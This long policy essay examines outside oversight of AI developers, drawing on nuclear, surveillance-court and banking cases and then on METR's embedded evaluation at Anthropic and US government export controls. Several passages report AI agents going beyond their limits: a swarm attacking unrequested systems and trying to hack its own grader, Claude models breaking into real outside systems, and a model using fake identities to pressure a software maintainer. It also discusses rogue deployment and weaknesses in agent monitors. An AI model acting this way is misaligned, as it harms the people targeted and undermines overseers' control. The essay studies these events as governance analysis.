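The warning that finally led to the discovery came from another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, where workers found serious cracks in the same kind of tubes in spring 2001. The NRC and the industry then ranked 69 similar reactors by risk, and the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. A regulator overseeing a single AI developer would have no similar company to learn from.

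### Seven weeks' delay and who was to blame

FirstEnergy wanted to keep the plant running until the end of March 2002, when it planned to shut down for refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 31, but then accepted February 16 as a compromise. The NRC's inspector general found that the delay "was driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the company. He also found that the agency appeared to demand absolute proof of danger before it would shut a plant down.

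In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the commission's chairman rejected almost all of this (Meserve, 2003). He replied that the experts had unanimously found no significant safety concern, that the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted, and that nobody at the NRC had known about the hole. He called the criticism "Monday-morning quarterbacking". He conceded only that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's temporary safety measures.

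The chairman was right that investigators should judge a decision by what officials knew when they made it, but this decision looks poor even by that standard. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even that low estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. The experts who agreed unanimously had also relied partly on false information. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC in 2001.

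However, the delay was probably less serious than the years of missed symptoms. The NRC later estimated that the reactor could have run for another two to 13 months after February 16 before the lid failed. By that estimate, even FirstEnergy's preferred shutdown date would have come before the failure, though perhaps by only a couple of weeks.

Once the problem was widely known, the plant stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, and the company replaced the plant's management. Before allowing a restart, the NRC required FirstEnergy to assess its safety culture and fix the programmes that had failed. It also required an independent assessment every year for five years. The NRC could formally only permit or forbid a restart, but these conditions gave it a large say in how the company ran the plant. This was a sensible use of power over one of about a hundred American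 reactors, but it shows how easily a regulator that can stop an operation can end up directing it.

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* lists a task force's 51 recommendations for preventing a repeat. The agency accepted a good deal of criticism of its inspections. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) reports that NRC staff acknowledged an "institutional failure" in 2000. But the agency rejected GAO's recommendations to find new ways of spotting problems early and to write guidance on when to shut a plant down.

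### A court that hears one side

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on secret requests to wiretap suspected spies and terrorists in the United States. Congress created it in 1978, and the chief justice alone chooses its 11 judges. It can refuse a request before any surveillance begins, but it usually hears only from government lawyers and has no investigators of its own.

From 1979 to 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved more than 33,900 requests and rejected 11. That approval rate can't settle whether the court is a rubber stamp, as critics say. *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (Clarke, 2014) points out that ordinary courts approve almost as high a share of criminal wiretaps. Government lawyers learn what the judges will accept and can fix or withdraw weak requests. In a 2013 letter to the Senate, presiding judge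 Reggie Walton reported that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of requests over three months. In 2017, the court fully rejected 26 of about 1,600 requests and modified 391.

A judge can improve a request only if the facts in it are true and complete. In October 2016 the court let the FBI wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and then renewed the order three times. *Review of Four FISA Applications*, a 2019 report by the Justice Department's inspector general, found 17 significant errors and omissions in these requests. The FBI had not told the court that Page had an approved relationship with another government agency, to which he had reported contacts with Russian intelligence officers. In January 2017 the main source behind some of the FBI's evidence contradicted that evidence, and over the following months the FBI asked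 for two more renewals without telling the court about the contradiction.

During the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for the other agency, and he later pleaded guilty. Horowitz found no evidence that the agents handling the case had intentionally misled the court, but he did not get satisfactory explanations for the errors. The Justice Department conceded that the last two orders had been invalid.

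More than three years passed between the first order and the report. Horowitz uncovered the omissions because he could read more than a million records and interview over a hundred people, which the judges could not do. Without an inspector inside the department, the court might never have learned the full story.

When the government admits a problem, the court can act quickly. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the National Security Agency had been breaking the court's rules for searching Americans' phone records. The agency was checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required legal standard. About seven weeks later, in early March, Judge Walton ordered the agency to get the court's approval for each search. But the violations had started in 2006, and the court did not learn of them for nearly three years.

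A court that had to approve an AI developer's training runs would have the same difficulty. It could delay or refuse a dangerous run, but the judge would probably not notice if the developer left out a failed test. Adding a lawyer to argue against the developer would help only if that lawyer had access to the developer's staff and records.

### Failures are easier to find than successes

These cases are famous because something went badly wrong. They show that an overseer with excellent access can still fail, and they are good evidence about how that happens. But nobody holds a hearing when a supervisor quietly makes a bank hold more cash and the bank survives, so the cases don't show how often overseers succeed or what would have happened without them.

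Secrecy makes the record of oversight harder to judge. Documents about bank supervision are normally confidential, and the Federal Reserve released those in its *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* only because of the exceptional circumstances of the bank's failure. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators can find worrying memos at almost any large organization, so it matters whether the ones that failed had more of them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. There is no such comparison for the leaks at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and other plants may have had similar readings without developing a hole.

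Statistical studies avoid some of these problems because they include banks that did not fail. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks across the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in their district, so a bank can get more attention than an equally large one elsewhere only because its neighbours are smaller. The banks that got more attention made less risky loans, had less volatile earnings and did better in downturns, with no sign of slower growth or lower profits.

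This is the best evidence that outside supervision works in ordinary times, though the matched banks may still have differed in unmeasured ways. It also suggests that the decline in supervisors' hours at Silicon Valley Bank between 2017 and 2019 may have mattered. But the study compared more supervision with less at banks that all had their own auditors and risk managers, so it does not show whether supervisors could replace those people.

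*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares how federal and state supervisors rated the same American banks under the same rules. The comparison was possible because the two take turns examining many banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. States whose supervisors were more lenient relative to the federal ones had more bank failures.

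The researchers linked state supervisors' leniency to the greater weight they gave the local economy and, to some extent, to their having fewer resources. They found no support for the theory that the supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Barring officials who oversee AI from taking jobs at the developer would therefore not be enough to prevent leniency, since an honest official who worries about employment, tax revenue or a race with China may also go easy on a developer. Rotating inspections between two overseers who answer to different governments could help reveal such leniency, even if there is only one developer to inspect.

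After the Page report, Horowitz's office reviewed 29 other FBI wiretap requests, and the results were less reassuring about the surveillance court. The FBI could not find the required file of supporting evidence for four of the requests. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements, an average of about 20 each. The Justice Department later judged only four of the errors it confirmed to be material. Sloppiness was therefore common, but mistakes as serious as those in the Page case were probably rare.

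### The long safety records

Air travel has become much safer. Barnett and Reis Torres (2024), in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, estimate that passengers worldwide faced one death per 13.7 million boardings between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes, compared with one per 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. Better engines, navigation and pilot training explain some of the improvement, but the record makes it hard to argue that aviation oversight is useless.

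American nuclear power also has a good record, with no meltdown at a commercial plant since Three Mile Island in 1979. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if meltdowns happened once every 16 years on average, there would be about a 5% chance of going 47 years without one. The near miss at Davis-Besse is another reason for caution.

Neither aviation nor nuclear power achieved its safety record through outside checks alone. Since about 1980, airlines have trained junior pilots to challenge their captains, after crashes in which a co-pilot had noticed a problem but deferred. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up their own institute, which sends experts from other plants to review each member. These experts have a strong reason to be honest, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. These records therefore support combining outside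 oversight with internal critics and peer review, but a dominant AI developer would have no peers to review it.

### Employees who knew

In most of these cases, someone inside the organization had the decisive information well before the overseer understood the danger. The main exception is Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors received the bank's stress tests through routine reporting and needed no whistleblower. This compulsory reporting worked because the bank had to calculate the numbers anyway. Boeing had no routine report from which the FAA would have learned of a representative's private doubts.

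An overseer may miss the main fault even after an insider's warning. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Boeing's 737 factory, emailed the programme's general manager that he would hesitate to put his family on a Boeing plane. He met the manager in July and suggested halting production. According to Pierson, he said the military would stop in such circumstances, and the manager replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization". Boeing kept increasing production, and the first crash came about three months after the meeting. But Pierson was worried about manufacturing defects, and investigators mainly blamed the design of MCAS, the plane's flight-control software. An overseer he had warned might have inspected the factory and still missed the software.

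The timing of disclosure also matters. Whistleblowers and internal documents helped Congress explain the MAX crashes, but only after 346 people had died. Judges had been approving the phone records programme for seven years when the public learned of it in 2013, and it came out only because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a secret court order. Congress ended the government's bulk collection in 2015, after a federal appeals court had ruled it illegal. The surveillance court already knew the programme's basic design and had accepted it, but the leak brought in other overseers who disagreed.

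Aviation has an easier way of getting such information early. Since 1976, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA, the US space agency. NASA cannot punish them, and it removes their names before sharing the reports so that their employers do not learn who they are. The FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations that people report promptly. An AI developer under unified command could take part in a similar scheme without giving any employee a veto. Its leader would only have to tolerate staff who talk to outsiders. But if only a few dozen people work on the company's most secret project, removing names might not be enough to protect those who report.

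## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Bank supervisors and resident nuclear inspectors work alongside the people they check, and in 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began to let outsiders do something similar. Most of the evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses the abilities and risks of frontier models. Its work is the closest thing to a direct trial of outside oversight at a leading AI developer. The trial can show how much an outsider learns when a company cooperates, and how much of that the company lets the outsider publish. It cannot show whether outside oversight could replace internal checks at a dominant developer, because Anthropic has close competitors and kept its own risk assessment teams throughout.

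### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's first reviews tested Anthropic's arguments more than its models. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that its models would act on their own in ways that helped cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR agreed with the conclusion, and had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations.

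Anthropic also shared the unredacted version of its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, then sent a changed version on March 3. METR (2026) reviewed both and explained how its two reviews differed. This is useful because the public learns little about how well a company checks its own work if a reviewer lets the company correct its mistakes before anyone else sees them.

The most critical of these reviews came in May. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) did not think the report supported this. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR had found in earlier research that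 people who answer such surveys are poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it.

METR still accepted the conclusion, based on other evidence. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported since the model's release that it had automated any of them. This is a reasonable way to judge a model already in wide use. But evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model, and would never exist for a model that a company used only internally.

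Redactions mattered little in the May review because Anthropic had already left much of the sensitive evidence out of its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw some of this material through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude it.

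METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16. It examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", roughly a group of AI agents running outside their developer's control. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions.

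Studying four companies at once also gives each of them a reason to take part, since refusing while three rivals agree would look bad.

### What Anthropic pledged and what it offered

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), published on September 1, 2026, was a shorter review. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR could also run the model for ten business days and see its reasoning. METR ran only a small number of tests itself, so it had to accept most of the 212 scores without verifying them. It wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic did not pay for the review.

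That month Anthropic's chief executive promised much deeper access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The swarm had also tried to hack into the program grading its performance. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws might be able to take over the entire internet.

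Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Without such a team, rivals and governments would have little reason to believe a company that said it was slowing down. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.

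Anthropic announced on October 15 that outside evaluators' access had begun. The company had also signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face.

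According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive information in categories set beforehand, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

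Within weeks, Anthropic seems to have delivered most of the access that Amodei promised. The arrangement is weaker once an evaluator finds a problem. Amodei wants companies to take adequate time to make their models safe, and wants evaluators to confirm that they have. But if METR concluded that Anthropic was moving too fast, it could say so but could not make Anthropic wait.

Both Amodei and Anthropic compare the arrangement with bank supervision. METR is more open than a bank supervisor because it publishes its work, whereas the Federal Reserve released its findings about Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank had failed. But bank supervisors have more power than METR, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors and faces legal penalties if it ignores them for long enough. Anthropic appears to recognize this gap, since it aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support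 the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

Evaluators need more than access. At a conference on the day of the announcement, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. She also said that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weak model outperform a stronger one. Hugging Face may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, so Solaiman has an interest in how people judge them. Even so, a second evaluator would struggle to check METR's work without shared methods.

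### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most complete result so far. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for oversight because faster research leaves less time to notice a problem and act on it.

The work ran from August 12 to October 29, so it began before Amodei made his pledge. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, which comes to roughly 28 weeks of one person's time. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

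METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Much of the public evidence for this comes from a single index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

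Even that interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave answers between 1.1 and 2.9, and most fitted about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later progress look more dramatic than it was.

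METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace and the causes add up, it would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much to credit AI.

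Employees' impressions of their productivity were much less useful. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it, and may learn nothing from the result. Even honest, well-placed insiders can be far off, so asking staff is a risky way for an overseer to learn about a company.

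Later reports of the result left out most of these qualifications. AP (2026) opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair headline, but a legislator who read nothing else would not learn that one reasonable analysis gave a factor of 1.1.

### Scores from models that METR did not run

Published accounts differ on whether METR examined Anthropic's unreleased models. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR reviewed performance data for the models but lacked unrestricted access to them. Brinsa writes that METR neither asked to try them nor had the chance. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes "benchmark scores for internal models", training data, forecasts and interviews, but not use of the models.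 So METR examined records of how the unreleased models performed and relied on Anthropic to have tested them properly.

Those records included scores for recent internal models, which raised the estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9. The scores make it hard to believe that Anthropic made one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue this. METR also learned when models became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which can be well before their public release, if they are released at all.

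Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They are among the best-informed outsiders in the field. Their estimates might still be right, given the uncertainty, but their surprise suggests that following a company's public releases is a poor substitute for inside access.

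METR published its report a week after finishing the work, which is quick for a report of this kind. But about 12 weeks passed between the start of the work and publication. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in 24 weeks.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Deep access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and said this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

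METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators from the private figures, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, since the difference between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing given the wide uncertainty METR later reported. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best guess, so calling it false would be unfair, but it presented the question as settled when Anthropic's own staff thought it was close.

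The wording matters more because Anthropic has promised to watch for certain levels of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a separate post, writing that the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed, based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy.

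METR published that disagreement on November 5, nearly four months after the date it concerned. By then, METR had evaluated a newer model, Mythos 5.1. The delay reduced the time that an early warning is supposed to give the public to prepare.

The doubt that METR publicized was first written down by Anthropic's own staff. METR had the access and independence to make it public, but someone at Anthropic first had to estimate the acceleration honestly and admit that it might exceed two. If the company had discouraged its staff from writing such things, METR would have had to work out the uncertainty itself from raw data. People who write private risk reports in future will also know that METR may compare their wording with the public version, and some may write more cautiously. A company that wants the comparison to stay useful would have to make the public version franker.

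### The evidence METR could not publish

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment, whereas the October terms allowed redactions only in predefined categories. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR did keep one valuable protection, the freedom to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on what was missing. A table in the assessment describes evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also wrote that it could hardly describe some redactions without revealing the secrets they protected.

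According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other companies speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, gave the same reason and added that the details had commercial value. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

This reason is better than it may sound, because Amodei wants the industry to slow down and a public report on how Anthropic doubled its pace might speed it up. But the same argument could justify withholding almost any evidence about how fast AI research is moving, and the public needs that evidence to judge whether Anthropic should slow down. Anthropic alone also decides when the argument applies. METR recorded the company's reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal."

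A company may have an innocent reason for silence, such as protecting trade secrets, so readers cannot simply treat it as bad news. METR's notices reduce this problem, because an outsider has seen the evidence Anthropic withheld and drawn conclusions from it. But readers have to trust METR, and no second evaluator can check whether it read the evidence correctly. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted case for acceleration is stronger than the published one, and he may be right. However, METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

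Someone could review the full version without making it public. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. This would let someone besides METR assess METR's conclusions, and it would keep the secrets from competitors as long as Congress did not leak them.

Anthropic also limited what METR could look for. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company may have had an innocent reason, but the amount of computing power used for each purpose is one of the few facts about AI safety that an outsider could verify by measurement. Checking it would also be a natural way to test whether a company that promises to slow down for safety is doing so.

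### Is METR a meaningful check?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. The piece appeared in mid-September, a few days after Amodei's essay drew attention and before Anthropic announced its terms.

METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would force METR to step aside. There are also indirect financial links. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic, and it funded the organization from which METR emerged. METR recently received $10 million from a programme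 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. This seems a weaker objection, because METR mostly used its free access at Anthropic to analyse Anthropic's data, and an evaluator that had to buy access would be paying the company. The auditors in Gujarat had a more serious conflict of interest, since the plants both chose and paid them. METR's refusal of cash addresses the conflict over payment, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators.

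The prospect of a job at the company is another possible conflict of interest. One member of METR's team discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. In American banking, researchers found no sign that the hope of a job at a bank made supervisors lenient. But AI evaluators have unusually similar skills to the people they evaluate, and may be able to earn much more doing similar work at the company they are evaluating.

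Gyges doubts that an organization as small as METR could even record what Anthropic does. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and METR's interviews reached fewer than one in a hundred Anthropic employees. Two and a half people were enough to produce a substantial result on the narrow question of acceleration. But Amodei's list of duties is far longer and includes watching for incidents and checking every commitment, which would take many more people working all year round.

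The most serious objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges would prefer a contract that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. According to Bot Mutiny, METR has acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic showed that it is willing to use its discretion when it dropped the check on computing power, though it is hard to tell from one case how often it would do so.

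The record since Gyges wrote is better than "fig leaf" suggests. In May, METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, yet in August it received more access. In November it contradicted Anthropic's public account of its own acceleration and drew attention to the redactions, which an evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing its host would not have done.

Anthropic's position may explain this as much as METR's courage does. Anthropic competes for customers, staff and political goodwill, and has staked its reputation on being more careful than its rivals, so it would lose a lot by expelling a critic. METR has also worked with Google, Meta and OpenAI, so it could go elsewhere. A dominant developer would need METR's good opinion much less, and METR would have no other frontier developer to study. A fixed term of access that the developer could not cut short would help in both situations,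 but a contract with a dominant developer would protect METR only to the extent that courts enforced it.

One way to judge such arrangements is by how well they would work if the company were dishonest. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that would withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. METR's assessment seems much closer to the first level than the last. Anthropic could decline individual requests, METR relied on it for the scores of unreleased models, and a company determined to mislead METR could have left out some records. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so, but the main reason to believe it didn't is trust in Anthropic.

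### Who found what first

Recent problems give a rough idea of what internal and outside checks each contribute. In the largest example of a company catching its own mistake, OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in internal alignment tests, Reuters reported in September 2026. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation but had accidentally left them connected to the internet.

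Anthropic also disclosed that its classifiers, the automatic filters for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that nobody outside the company had reported. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, the gap changed the company's assessment of risks from chemical and biological weapons.

Outside evaluators have also discovered problems themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. METR (2026) found weaknesses in the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and Bot Mutiny lists similar findings at OpenAI.

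| Problem | Who brought it to light | How |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of alignment standards | OpenAI | Tests before release |
| Claude models broke into outside systems | Anthropic | Investigation of its own tests |
| Eleven-month gap in classifiers | Anthropic | Disclosure in its risk report |
| Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities | UK AI Security Institute | Government testing |
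| Inadequate evidence and a miscounted survey answer | METR | Review of Anthropic's argument |
| Public wording more confident than private | METR | Comparison of two versions |
| Weaknesses in monitoring AI agents | METR and others | Tests from inside the companies |

The tally is three to four, but counting Anthropic's four incidents separately or leaving out the miscounted answer would change it. The kinds of problem each side found are more informative. The companies mostly found dangerous behaviour and broken safeguards, which they could notice because they run the models all day. Apart from the British testers, the outsiders mostly found weak arguments, misleading wording and poor defences, which are hard for the people who produced them to see.

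The tally leaves out problems that companies found and chose not to disclose, which favours the companies. It also leaves out faults that engineers fixed before anyone noticed, while METR publishes its criticisms, which favours outsiders. GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case for relying on outsiders alone, because OpenAI never released it. Only OpenAI's staff and the testers it approved could have noticed the model's failings in ordinary use.

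## Governments as the outside check on AI developers

A government can make an AI company stop, whereas METR can embarrass a company but not compel it. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models, and two weeks later it got OpenAI to hold back a new one. These events are the best evidence so far on whether a government is strong enough to control a leading developer, whether it can act in time, and how it uses its power.

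### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. The Trump administration had opposed AI regulation until then, but on June 2 the president signed an executive order about the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. According to the law firm DWT (2026), the order encouraged developers to show the government their models before release but did not require it, and expressly disclaimed any intention of creating a licensing system. Officials had until August 1 to design a voluntary framework. MoFo's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes a framework in which a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, and could help choose those partners.

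On June 12, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to them. Anthropic disabled both models the same day, presumably because it had no quick way to sort its users by nationality.

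Commerce later let some trusted partners use the models, and it lifted the controls on June 30. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable was back online worldwide on July 1. DW also reported that Anthropic would cooperate with the government on an AI protocol, so the government may have got something in return for lifting the controls.

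On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) wrote that the government had vetted these partners, but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who they were. OpenAI did not want government vetting of early users to become the norm. On July 8, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

The government had enough power to compel the withdrawal. It didn't need police or its own AI, because Anthropic's managers and staff expected to obey the law. The withdrawal also worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models, whereas the government could not have recalled published weights by sending a letter.

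Lutnick also acted faster than the overseers of Silicon Valley Bank, who spent almost seven months drafting an agreement. But he saved time by skipping steps that might have brought in more information. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). People outside the government therefore have little basis for judging whether the officials understood the danger, or whether the models had changed at all by the time the officials lifted the controls 18 days later.

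### Licensing without a licensing law

Several critics think the government now has a licensing system in all but name. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it "de facto". Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and makes the argument at greater length in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In his view, no single step created the system, but when OpenAI received its own request, it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

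A voluntary request is much harder to challenge in court than an order. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits for AI models without a statute authorizing it, and that the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. If OpenAI agrees to limit a release, a judge has no order to strike down, even if OpenAI agreed mainly because it feared being ordered to.

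The administration's defenders have a reasonable case. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws could do a lot of damage before Congress passed a law, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly to the absence of rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes a harsher view, that the result is "arbitrary" and that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Nobody has shown that the June controls were part of that feud, though a court later found that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions in the earlier dispute.

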